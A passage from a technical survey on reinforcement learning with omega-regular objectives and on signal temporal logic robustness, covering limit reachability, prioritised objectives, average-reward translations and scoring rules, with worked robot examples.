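With a generative model, the number of samples per state and action is on the order of 1/p + B/ε², again ignoring logarithms. Here p is a lower bound on the probabilities of possible transitions inside the components, and B bounds the time a run takes to settle into its recurring behaviour. The first term counts the samples needed to discover the components, and the second counts those needed to estimate how likely the agent is to reach them. With p = 0.01, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 100 and 1,000. If p is instead one in a million, the first term is a million and dominates.

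Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do essentially better. The dependence on 1/p is unavoidable even when there is no constraint and runs settle almost at once. Suppose one action gives the agent a 50% chance of visiting a target infinitely often, while another leads to a room with a door that may be permanently locked. The room is worthless if the door never opens, but if it does open, the agent can go back and forth through it and visit a target on the other side infinitely often with probability 1. The agent needs about 1/p attempts to tell a locked door from one that opens with probability p on each attempt. This finite bound covers recurrence. For omega-regular objectives and constraints in general, they prove that a learner can converge in the limit.

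### Learning in the limit

An agent can be certain to eventually find an optimal policy for any omega-regular objective, even without knowing the probabilities. This was an open problem until Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) solved it in two steps in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*.

The first step translates the objective into an average reward. The reward machine used for this reads states and actions as well as labels, so the impossibility result for GF A does not apply to it. It records the automaton's state and every transition the agent has seen so far. From these transitions it computes which end components seem to satisfy the objective, and for each state in them it fixes one action, so that the agent stays inside the component and returns to the accepting states. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it follows these actions. If it deviates,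 it receives no reward until it discovers a new transition.

A robot that holds the loose rail looks safe at first and earns 1 per step. When the robot falls, the machine records a new transition and stops counting that rail as safe. The robot then earns nothing, so its long-run average reward is 0. A robot that only ever holds the firm rail earns 1 per step forever. In general, a run that keeps repeating the same actions eventually sees all their possible outcomes, so with probability 1 the machine cannot stay wrong forever. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the best achievable values of the two are equal.

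To remember which transitions the agent has seen, the machine needs a state for every possible set of them, so it may need 2^100 states for a product with 100 possible transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

In the second step, the agent learns to maximize the average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k². For any environment, there is some discount factor above which the optimal policies for the discounted reward are also optimal for the average reward. The sum of the failure probabilities is finite, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal for the average reward.

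The patrol robot shows why nobody can say which round that is. The short way past the pit was worth more at γ = 0.99 and the long way at γ = 0.999, so the better route changes somewhere between round 100 and round 1,000. The change comes later if the robot is less likely to slip. Since the average reward isn't PAC-learnable either, no analysis can give a general bound on the number of rounds.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* works more directly, without rewards or discount factors. The smallest transition probability is unknown, so in stage k the algorithm assumes it is at least 1/2^k, and also uses 1/2^k as its accuracy and failure probability. It simulates the environment, shrinks the end components it finds, computes upper and lower bounds on the chance of reaching the goal, and extracts a policy.

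Suppose the true smallest probability is 0.01 and the best policy beats the runner-up by 0.001. From stage 7 the guess is correct, so each stage's guarantee holds. From stage 10 the accuracy is finer than the 0.001 gap, so a policy within that accuracy must be optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 10 onwards add up to about 0.2%, so with probability at least 99.8% every policy from then on is optimal.

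As described earlier, such a result carries over from reachability to all omega-regular objectives, here without ζ. The states from which some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible, and the remaining task is to reach one of them. The paper describes the guarantee of Le and colleagues as weaker because only the values converge, but their theorem also states that all policies are optimal from some round on. The paper's real advance is to make the stage depend on the environment's smallest probability and the gap between its best policies, instead of on an unknown discount factor.

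Worst-case bounds on these properties have little practical use. For nine states, four actions and probabilities in whole hundredths, the paper's lower bound on the gap is about 10^−171, which the accuracy reaches only at stage 569. In theory, each stage also needs an enormous number of simulations, and the program tested in the paper uses practical adjustments.

On nine standard benchmarks, policy quality stopped changing at a median of stage 2. On one of the nine, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal was 0, so every policy was optimal. On a dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds on its value began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had no evidence until then that its policy was optimal.

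## Richer specification languages built on limit reachability

With limit reachability, an agent needs only an occasional reward for progress and never has to find an end component. A designer could therefore change what counts as progress, or how much reward it earns, and keep the rest of the method. This suggests that limit reachability could support richer specification languages for objectives that are awkward or impossible to express as omega-regular ones.

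The suggestion is a research programme rather than a theorem, because each new language needs its own construction and proof. According to the summary of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) award, the researchers aim for translations that are faithful, so that a higher reward means a higher probability of satisfying the objective, and effective, so that learning algorithms learn quickly and reliably from the reward. A faithful translation can still produce a reward from which algorithms learn slowly or unreliably.

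### Several objectives in order of priority

The patrol formula is satisfied only if the robot meets all three requirements. If the robot cannot meet them all, every policy has satisfaction probability 0, so the formula cannot be used to decide which requirement to give up.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranks the objectives instead. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the most important objective. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then maximises the probability of satisfying the next objective, and so on. An extended version, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), also lets the designer weight the objectives.

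In one of their examples, a robot on a grid of 4 by 7 cells has to keep visiting one of two pairs of cells, avoid hazards, and reach a charger at least once. Where there is room, each move carries it one or two cells with equal probability, so it can overshoot into a hazard. The agent learned a different policy for each order of priority:

| Order of priority | Keeps visiting a pair | Avoids hazards | Reaches a charger |
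|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, then hazards, then charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Hazards, then visits, then charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Visits, then hazards and charger equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the first order, the robot heads for a charger only if it has already entered a hazard, because it can then do no worse on the second objective.

The obvious reward design can lead a robot to neglect a minor objective even when it could satisfy both that and the main one. The design runs one automaton per objective, and the reward at the target depends on which automaton has just taken an accepting transition, say 10 for the main objective and 1 for the minor one. The problem arises when the robot makes progress on the minor objective more often. Suppose it takes nine minor accepting transitions for every main one. With ζ near 1, the run is about equally likely to end at any of these ten transitions,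 so its average reward is 1.9. The robot would get 10 by making no progress on the minor objective.

Hahn and colleagues add a tracker that stores one bit per objective. A bit switches on when its automaton takes an accepting transition. The agent gets an extra action, "cash in", which switches all the bits off. Only this action can lead to the target, which it does with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent then earns the combined weight of the bits that were on. A robot that waits for both bits to switch on before cashing in earns 11, however rarely the main objective makes progress.

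The weights have to be far enough apart to act as a ranking. In the grid example, suppose the designer wants the first order of priority and chooses the weights 4, 2 and 1. The policy in the first row is worth 4 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 5.75, but the policy in the third row is worth 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the agent learns the wrong one. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, the first row is worth 29 and the third 28.5.

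Hahn and colleagues prove that it is enough for each weight to be at least 1 + 1/p times the next, provided that ζ is then close enough to 1. Among policies that always take the same action in the same product state, p is the smallest nonzero difference between two policies in the probability of satisfying any single objective. If p is 0.25, a factor of 5 is enough. But p depends on transition probabilities that the designer does not know, so they have to guess the weights as well as ζ. The experiments used a factor of 10 or 20.

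Weights are also useful without a ranking, when a designer wants to see how much improving one objective worsens the other. Suppose an agent has two coins, which land heads with probability 1/12 and 1/4. It may flip both up to four times, or simply set both to heads. It wants the first coin never to show heads and the second to show heads eventually. With equal weights, the agent learned to flip four times, which satisfies the two objectives with probabilities 0.71 and 0.68. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it learned to flip twice, which gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.44. Flipping once would have lowered the weighted score by only about 0.003, so the learner can distinguish small differences, at least in a model of this size. Repeating this for many weights traces the Pareto curve, the set of trade-offs where neither probability can rise unless the other falls.

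Each additional objective enlarges the product. Hahn and colleagues gave an agent seven equally weighted objectives, one for each bridge of Königsberg, where no walk crosses every bridge exactly once and the best crosses six. The environment has 19 states, but the product has 19 × 3⁷ × 2⁷ = 5,318,784, with a factor of 3 for each automaton and a factor of 2 for each bit in the tracker. The agent still found a walk over six bridges in under four seconds, because the program builds only the parts of the product that the agent visits.

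A model of a virus spreading through a computer network has a product about a hundredth as large, yet it took more than three minutes under one order of priority. In that case, the agent had to discover a long sequence of actions, and the two objectives interfered with each other. Hahn and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each model. They also note that ranking safety first does not ensure safe behaviour during training, when the agent may enter many hazards before it learns to avoid them.

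### Rewards subject to a logical condition

A ranked list of formulas still contains only true-or-false objectives. An omega-regular reward machine combines a formula with a numerical objective by attaching a reward to every transition of a Büchi automaton. The agent then maximises the discounted reward among the policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

In the paper that introduced these machines, Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire dangles across the passage between two of them. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire. Trying to fix it destroys the robot one time in five, but a successful repair opens a shorter circuit. If the robot earns a reward for each completed round, the discounted reward favours fixing the wire. When the designer also marks the end of a round as accepting,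 completing rounds forever takes precedence, and the robot learned to leave the wire alone.

They also suggest letting an agent alter some of its observations for a penalty, so that it must satisfy the formula while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. Or the formula could be a commitment that stops the agent from chasing tempting short-term rewards.

A specification in this language may have no best policy. Suppose the agent chooses a letter at each step and gets a reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, but has to choose *b* infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, choosing *a* forever would give a total discounted reward of 100, but it violates the condition. Choosing *a* for 500 steps and *b* from then on satisfies the condition and gives 99.3, and switching later always gives slightly more. The agent can therefore only aim to get within some small distance of 100.

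The reward construction has two phases. In phase 1 the agent collects the machine's rewards without discounting, but after every step it moves to phase 2 with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the designer's discount factor. The chance that it is still in phase 1 after n steps is λⁿ, so the expected total is exactly the discounted reward. Phase 2 is ordinary limit reachability, except that the target pays f instead of 1. The agent therefore maximises a quantity close to

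discounted reward + f × satisfaction probability.

Phase 2 begins in the state where phase 1 ended, so a robot that falls into the pit in phase 1 earns nothing in phase 2. Hahn and colleagues prove that if f is large enough, and ζ is then close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the total also maximises the satisfaction probability and comes arbitrarily close to the best discounted reward among policies that do so. After learning, the agent follows its phase 1 policy for a fixed number of steps, then switches to its phase 2 policy for good. With λ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, all rewards after the first thousand steps are together worth less than 0.005.

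How large f has to be depends on the environment. Suppose the robot on the patrol floor earns 1 for each region it reaches in turn, with λ = 0.9, and the patrol formula is the condition. The short way past the pit is then still the better choice in phase 1 unless f exceeds about 35, or about 360 if the robot slips one time in a thousand. A designer without a formula needed the same values for the penalty on falling into the pit. The machine explicitly gives the patrol priority, but the learner won't follow that priority if f is too small, and the experiments' default of 10 would be too small here.

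The experiments covered nine models, with products of 6 to 1,254 states. In each, the learned values matched those that linear programs computed from the full model. The office with the wire has a product of 876 states, but training took 350,000 episodes and nearly three minutes. Rewards were so far away that Hahn and colleagues had to start the Q-learning table with high values, which encourage the agent to try new actions.

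### Learning in a single lifetime

Limit reachability ends an episode whenever the agent reaches the target, and the agent then restarts from its initial state. A robot that runs a factory can't do that. If it has only one lifetime, a wrong jump in a limit-deterministic automaton is permanent, and the robot learns nothing more about the alternatives.

Kazemi and colleagues therefore replace the target with an average reward, with two restrictions. The objective has to be an *absolute liveness* specification, which means that a trace that satisfies it still does after any finite prefix is added. The formulas F A, GF A and FG A qualify, but G ¬hazard does not, because a trace that starts in the hazard violates it whatever follows. The environment has to be *communicating*, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

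The patrol violates both restrictions. A designer could put a ladder in the pit and replace the patrol formula φ with F φ, which requires the robot to patrol safely from some moment on. The robot could then fall in any finite number of times and still satisfy the formula.

Under the two restrictions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. This removes the earlier objection to giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, which was that a policy that accepts often but may end in a trap can have the highest average reward. In an environment without traps, the robot can always reach the loop with the highest average reward, so it can achieve that average with probability 1.

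However, the automaton may also have traps. For the objective (FG A) ∨ (FG ¬A), it has to commit irreversibly to either A or "not A". Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action, which returns the automaton to its initial state while the robot stays where it is. Each reset incurs a penalty. Without the penalty, a robot with the objective FG A could stay in A for a while, leave, reset and commit again, repeating this forever and earning nearly as much reward as a robot that stays in A.

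They prove that a penalty above 1/p is enough, where p is a lower bound on how often a policy resets in the long run if it never stops resetting. If, among such policies, the one that resets least often does so once every 200 steps, a penalty above 200 is enough. As with ζ and f, the designer cannot compute this number without knowing the environment. The guarantee covers policies that always take the same action in the same product state. A policy with unlimited memory could reset after one step in A, then after two, then after three, and earn the full average reward while violating FG A.

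The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, keeps a running estimate r of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward ρ instead of discounting:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ρ − r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with limit reachability and with another method based on discounting. They used ten models, sampled 200 combinations of settings for each method and model, and let the agent learn for ten million steps without restarting it. On many of the models, neither older method succeeded with any combination, while the new method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 on every model with at least some combinations. Limit reachability was not designed for these conditions, however. When they allowed restarts for the older methods and tuned all settings by hand, the new method was faster than limit reachability on four models and slower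 on five. Its best result relative to limit reachability was on a small frozen lake (1 second against 20), and its worst was on a grid with two agents (16 seconds against 3).

Le and colleagues give a translation to average reward that needs neither restriction, but its reward machine can be exponentially large, whereas Kazemi and colleagues need only the automaton and a reset.

Their method can also maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. It adds a bit to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward. At each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β, and every step then earns less than any ordinary reward until the agent takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. In effect, this tests at random moments whether the agent can still make progress. For small enough β and large enough penalties,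 the learned policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes within any chosen distance of the best average reward. On each of seven models, the agent satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned a nearly optimal average reward.

This combination also exposes a weakness of GF. Suppose the robot must satisfy GF A and earns 1 for every step it stays outside A. If it stays outside for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198. It can average 1 only if the waits between visits grow without limit. GF A alone allows such waits, but adding the reward makes a policy with them optimal.

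### Opponents and call stacks

Limit-deterministic automata can fail when the environment contains an opponent, rather than moving only by chance as it has so far. Suppose an opponent can push the robot out of A once, whenever it chooses, and the robot can then return and stay. The robot is certain to satisfy FG A if it always goes back. But the opponent can wait until the robot makes the automaton jump to "settled" and then push, so the automaton rejects. If the robot waits for the push before making the automaton jump, the opponent can simply never push, and the automaton rejects because it never jumps. Waiting would work against a random push, which comes eventually with probability 1.

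A deterministic parity automaton, which needs no guessing, gives each transition a number and accepts if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. For FG A, steps in A get a 1 and all other steps get a 2. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) turns such a condition into rewards, with a different reward and discount factor for each number. To speed up learning, the agent starts with only the smallest numbers active, and larger ones become active at random once they keep occurring. The paper proves that if a parameter ε is small enough, model-free algorithms converge to the policy with the highest satisfaction probability against the worst possible opponent. The proof takes ε to 0 much as limit reachability takes ζ to 1, but the reward uses discounting instead of a target state.

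A finite automaton also cannot check that deliveries never exceed orders, because the number of undelivered orders has no limit. A recursive program can track this number with its call stack, the list of calls that have not yet returned. If each order is a call and each delivery is a return, the height of the stack is the number of undelivered orders.

*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies agents in environments of this kind, which consist of several MDPs that can call one another or themselves. Its example is a robot that has to reach a goal without draining its battery. Each step at a charging station adds a unit of charge, represented as a call, and every action uses a unit, represented as a return. If the battery has no maximum charge, no ordinary reward machine can express this task.

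The agent cannot keep a table entry for every stack, because there are infinitely many. Hahn and colleagues observe that the stack matters only because it determines the reward the agent can expect after the current call returns. If an MDP has a single exit, that reward is the same whatever the agent does inside, so the agent can ignore it and learn one policy for every call. If the MDP has two exits, such as a front door and a back door, the better exit may depend on where the call came from, so the agent needs the value of each exit as an extra input. Their algorithm, Recursive Q-learning, converges when every MDP has one exit or the environment is deterministic.

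The general problem is much harder. Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every model of this kind, whether some policy earns more than a given amount. Approximately optimal values are still PAC-learnable if the designer knows certain bounds, including one on how quickly the stack shrinks on average.

The method assumes that every policy finishes in finite expected time, and the agent maximises its total reward up to that point. It therefore suits a delivery robot's shift but not an endless patrol, unless the designer makes the patrol stop at random. The method has the same authors as limit reachability but does not use that technique.

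### Margins and exact times

An automaton with rewards on its transitions can express a preference for low energy use or for time spent in the lobby, which no omega-regular language can do alone. The rewards can also depend on measurements. For example, if the speed limit is 4.2 metres per second, the designer could reward the robot at each step based on the difference between its speed and the limit.

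The agent would then maximise a sum or average of these margins, which can hide a near miss. Suppose one run has margins of 3, 3 and 0.1, and another has 1.5 at all three steps. The first has the larger sum, 6.1 against 4.5. But a speedometer error of 0.2 could conceal a violation only in the first run, so a cautious designer would compare the smallest margins. An automaton can record the smallest margin so far only if it has a separate state for every possible value.

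These extensions also keep time discrete, so a specification must still round deadlines to whole steps and use long chains of states to count those steps. A signal temporal logic formula includes both the threshold and the time interval, and a run is scored by its smallest margin relative to the threshold.

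## Signal temporal logic: thresholds, deadlines and degrees of satisfaction

Signal temporal logic (STL) began as a tool for testing physical systems, not for training agents. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, took a real-time logic with bounded time intervals and added a mapping from continuous values to propositions. Their program turns each formula into a monitor, which checks whether a recorded or simulated signal of finite length satisfies it. In a later paper, Maler and Nickovic give the example of a signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

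G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger on → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1))

These monitors output only yes or no. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) compares two signals that both obey the rule "after falling below −10, rise above 10 within two time units", but a little noise makes one of them break it. To tell such signals apart, the paper proposes measuring how much disturbance a signal can tolerate. Donzé and Maler extended the idea in 2010 to signals that arrive early or late.

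### Syntax, meaning and degree

A signal gives one or more real numbers for each moment. The simplest STL formula is a predicate, which compares a function of the signal with a threshold, as in x > 4. STL combines predicates with "not", "and", "or" and three temporal operators, each with a time interval:

- F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment between a and b from now;
- G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment between a and b from now;
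- φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment between a and b from now, and φ holds from now until then.

Each interval starts from the moment the operator applies. In the trigger example, the 300 time units start when |x| drops below 1, not when the trigger switches on.

The robustness degree follows the same structure. Write ρ(φ, t) for the degree to which the signal satisfies φ at time t. In discrete time, the rules are:

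- ρ(x > 4, t) = x(t) − 4, and similarly for other predicates;
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t);
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t), and ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) is the larger;
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b, and ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the largest;
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) takes, for each t′ from t + a to t + b, the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′. The degree is the largest of these results.

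"And" and "always" take the minimum degree of satisfaction because a single failure makes them false, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because a single success makes them true.

A signal satisfies the formula if its degree is positive and violates it if its degree is negative. A degree of zero is inconclusive, because the signal is exactly on a threshold. The two speeding robots that an automaton could not distinguish, with top speeds of 4.21 and 14.2 against a limit of 4.2, score −0.01 and −10. A robot with a top speed of 4.19 scores 0.01, and one that never exceeds 1 scores at least 3.2.

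Donzé, Ferrère and Maler's *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* gives an algorithm that computes the degree of satisfaction in time that grows only linearly with the length of the signal.

### A worked example

The formula G[0,2] F[0,2] (x > 4) requires that at times 0, 1 and 2, x is above 4 or will be within two steps. Take a signal with five samples:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
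| x | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Margin, x − 4 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| F[0,2] (x > 4): largest of this margin and the next two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | | |

The outer operator G[0,2] takes the smallest of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the robustness degree is 0.5.

Suppose every sample may be wrong by less than 0.5, in either direction. The value at time 2 stays above 4 and lies in all three windows, so the signal still satisfies the formula, though the degree may change, for instance to 0.1 if 4.5 becomes 4.1. An error of exactly 0.5 can make the signal violate the formula, because lowering 4.5 to 4 leaves no value above 4 in the first window. Larger errors don't always cause a violation. For example, adding 2 to every sample raises the degree to 2.5.

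The degree also shows how far a designer could tighten the threshold. This signal would still pass with x > 4.49, but not with x > 4.5.

A monitor may need samples up to time 4 to decide the formula, so the formula's horizon length is 4. A predicate has horizon length 0. "And", "or" and "until" take the larger horizon of their two parts, and each temporal operator, including "until", adds the upper end of its interval. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) gives the example G[0,10] F[1,6] φ, which has a horizon of 10 + 6 = 16 if φ is a predicate.

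The horizon is a worst case, and the degree can be settled sooner. In the example, the first three samples fix it at 0.5, because the first window is complete and later samples can't lower the maximum in any window. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that use this fact by tracking the range of degrees still possible as samples arrive.

### What the degree guarantees

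Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment, and use it to measure how far a signal is from the nearest one with the opposite verdict. This second distance is hard to compute directly, but they prove that the minimum and maximum rules never overestimate it. A disturbance smaller than the degree given by these rules therefore cannot change the verdict.

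However, the rules can understate how far a signal can move without violating the requirement. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Its margin in each range is 1, so the rules give 1. But together the ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by any amount less than 2. In a more extreme example, the signal must always satisfy "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0". No disturbance can make a signal violate this, yet a signal at 0 gets a degree of 0.

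Fainekos and Pappas prove that the rules give the exact distance for satisfied formulas that use only "and" and "always", and for violated formulas that use only "or" and "eventually". They use "robustness degree" only for the true distance and call the result of the rules an estimate. Many later papers, including the one by Aksaray and colleagues, use the term for the result of the rules.

The guarantee also depends on how the designer writes a predicate. The predicates x > 4 and 2x > 8 are true at the same moments, but the second has twice the margin. With 2x > 8, the worked example would have a degree of 1, but an error of 0.5 in x can still break the formula, because the degree then measures tolerated changes in 2x.

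### Is STL more expressive than omega-regular languages?

The answer depends on whether time is discrete, whether the intervals are bounded and whether the degree matters or only the verdict.

In a finite MDP with discrete time, each predicate in an STL formula is either true or false in each state, so the state's label can record it. If the formula has horizon T, whether it is satisfied depends only on the first T + 1 labels. There are finitely many such sequences, so an automaton can store the labels as it reads them and then accept or reject. LTL can also express the formula. For example, if p stands for x > 4 and ψ for p ∨ Xp ∨ XXp, then G[0,2] F[0,2] (x > 4) becomes ψ ∧ Xψ ∧ XXψ. Raman and colleagues point out this equivalence between discrete-time STL and LTL.

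In this setting, bounded STL therefore expresses no yes-or-no objective that omega-regular languages cannot, and it misses many that they can. It cannot express GF A, "never fall" or "eventually reach A", because no fixed number of labels is always enough to decide whether they hold. A designer can require a patrol with deadlines for the next 10,000 steps, but the formula then allows the robot to stop at step 10,001. However, every bounded formula is finitary, so its satisfaction probability is PAC-learnable.

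Some definitions of STL allow unbounded intervals, including the one in Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. STL can then express GF (x > 4), but in discrete time it is still only as expressive as LTL if we consider just its true-or-false verdicts. For example, it cannot state that p holds at every even step, which a small automaton can check. Omega-regular languages are therefore strictly more expressive than STL for verdicts in discrete time, whether or not STL's intervals are bounded.

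Unbounded intervals also make the degree less informative. Fainekos and Pappas consider the signal e^(−t), which approaches 0 but never reaches it. The signal violates F(x ≤ 0), but its margins come arbitrarily close to 0, so its degree is 0, the only value that doesn't show whether a signal satisfies the formula.

STL does add a compact way to write deadlines, even in discrete time. F[0,1000] p replaces a formula with a thousand nested X's, and F[0,1000000] p needs only three more digits. *Practical Reasoning in DatalogMTL* (2024), which concerns a rule language with time intervals, notes that rewriting such intervals in LTL causes an exponential blow-up. As with clocks, the shorter notation does not reduce what an agent has to remember.

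STL formulas also contain the numerical thresholds, so a designer can change a speed limit without defining a new proposition. Raman and colleagues add that the formulas use real time, so they are easier to read and do not change with the sampling rate.

### Continuous time

In continuous time, STL can express objectives that no omega-regular language can, such as the exact five-second deadline for replying to an alarm.

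This precision makes it harder to prove that a system is correct. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that verifying continuous-time STL is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine for every system whether all its possible signals satisfy a formula. They therefore sample the signal at fixed intervals and translate the formula into LTL, which an existing program can check. One of their formulas, for a 33-node model of the human heart, requires the ventricles to activate 180 to 240 milliseconds after the atria. At a thousand samples per second, this becomes 180 to 240 steps.

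Roop and colleagues prove that the sampled and continuous verdicts agree if the signal stays constant between samples. For signals that vary, they suggest sampling at no less than twice the highest frequency in the signal, and they claim that the samples then miss no relevant change. Samples at this rate make it possible to reconstruct the signal, but they can still miss a threshold crossing. For example, a sine wave that oscillates between 1 and −1 once per second violates G(x < 0.9) every second, but four evenly spaced samples per second can all land at about 0.71 or −0.71 and so satisfy the formula.

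Checking the robustness degree is safer. If every sampled speed is at least 0.5 below the limit, and the speed cannot rise by as much as 0.5 before the next sample, the robot also obeys the limit between samples. Fainekos and Pappas give similar conditions for more general formulas. They also require enough samples in each time interval in the formula, since a short interval could otherwise fall between two samples.

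### What a degree adds to a verdict

The robustness degree ranks runs, which no single omega-regular language can do, because a language only sorts them into two groups.

On a finite MDP, a collection of languages can reproduce the ranking given by a bounded STL formula's degrees of satisfaction. Each predicate takes finitely many values, so the formula has finitely many possible degrees. For any number r, whether the degree is above r depends only on the first T + 1 states, so an automaton can check it. A designer could recover the whole ranking by building one automaton for each possible degree. STL needs only one formula, and it works equally well when measurements can take any real value.

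The ranking's usefulness depends on whether the designer agrees with it. The minimum and maximum rules sometimes rank runs in ways that are hard to defend, and researchers have proposed many alternatives.

### One moment decides the score

Suppose the speed limit is 4.2 for ten steps. One robot drives at 3 except for a single step at 5.2, and another drives at 5.2 the whole time. Both have a degree of satisfaction of −1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues likewise complain that the standard rules cannot distinguish an isolated glitch from repeated violations. The rules also give "eventually" the same score whether a robot touches its goal once or stays there.

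Averaging the margins can make a violation look like a success. The robot with one glitch has nine margins of 1.2 and one of −1, so its average is 0.98, which is positive despite the violation. A score is called sound if positive values always indicate satisfaction and negative values always indicate violation, while 0 can indicate either.

*A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues) gives conditions that make a scoring rule sound. It calculates the positive and negative parts of a score separately and adds them at the end. For example, the positive part of "φ and ψ" may exceed zero only if the positive parts of both φ and ψ do, while for "φ or ψ" one is enough. Many combinations of minimum, maximum, sum and product meet these conditions.

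One of these combinations, Sum-Min, scores a satisfied "always" by its smallest margin but a violated one by the sum of its violations, so the robots in the example get −1 and −10. For a satisfied "eventually", Sum-Min adds up the positive margins, which rewards a robot for staying at its goal.

The sum no longer measures how much disturbance a signal can tolerate. On the five samples 1, 3, 4.5, 2 and 5, Sum-Min gives F[0,4] (x > 4) a score of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, even though lowering every sample by 1 leaves no value above 4. A designer who wants to use the score as a safety margin should keep the minimum and maximum.

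Small changes to a rule can also destroy soundness. Haghighi and colleagues proposed a smooth cumulative score, which adds up scores over time and replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation that suits gradient-based optimisation. But the smooth version of "the larger of x and 0" is slightly above 0 even when x is negative. With the setting that Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues use, a predicate that fails by 0.1 still gets a positive part of about 0.03. They warn that violations may therefore receive positive scores and be missed in testing, and they construct a smooth alternative that is sound.

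Akazaki and Hasuo instead extended the logic to AvSTL, which adds averaged versions of the temporal operators. A designer can use these in one part of a formula and the ordinary operators elsewhere.

### Margins in different units

The rule for "and" compares margins even when they measure different things. Suppose a robot must keep its battery above 20% and stay more than 0.3 metres from the wall. The table gives the smallest margins of two runs:

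| | Battery margin | Wall margin | Degree in metres | Degree in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5 points | 0.2 m | 0.2 | 5 |
| Run 2 | 2 points | 0.4 m | 0.4 | 2 |

Run 2 ranks higher if the designer measures the distance in metres, but run 1 ranks higher if the designer uses centimetres. Both runs satisfy the formula in either unit, so the choice of unit affects only their ranking.

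A simple remedy is to divide each margin by the largest error expected in that measurement. If the battery reading may be wrong by 1 point and the distance by 0.1 metres, runs 1 and 2 both score 2. Each could tolerate errors twice as large as the largest expected, and the choice of units no longer affects the score. However, the designer has to choose these error bounds, and the result depends on them much as a hand-written reward depends on its penalties.

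Some of the scoring rules that Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues compare also make rankings less dependent on units. If a rule scores "and" by multiplying positive margins, runs 1 and 2 score 1 and 0.8 in metres, and 100 and 80 in centimetres, so run 1 is better in both. This works only while both requirements hold, because the rule scores a failure by its largest violation, which depends on the units again. Another rule gives every predicate the same fixed score if it is true and the negative of that score if it is false. Units then have no effect, but the score no longer reflects how narrowly a signal passed or failed.

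### Signals that arrive early or late

The robustness degree measures errors in value but not in timing. If the signal in the worked example arrives one step late and the first value fills the gap, the signal becomes 1, 1, 3, 4.5 and 2. The first window then contains no value above 4, so the degree falls from 0.5 to −1.

Temporal robustness is the largest time shift that leaves the verdict unchanged. For the worked example it is 0 steps, since a delay of one step violates the formula. According to *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Donzé and Maler made an initial attempt to define it but did not analyse its properties or use it to design controllers.

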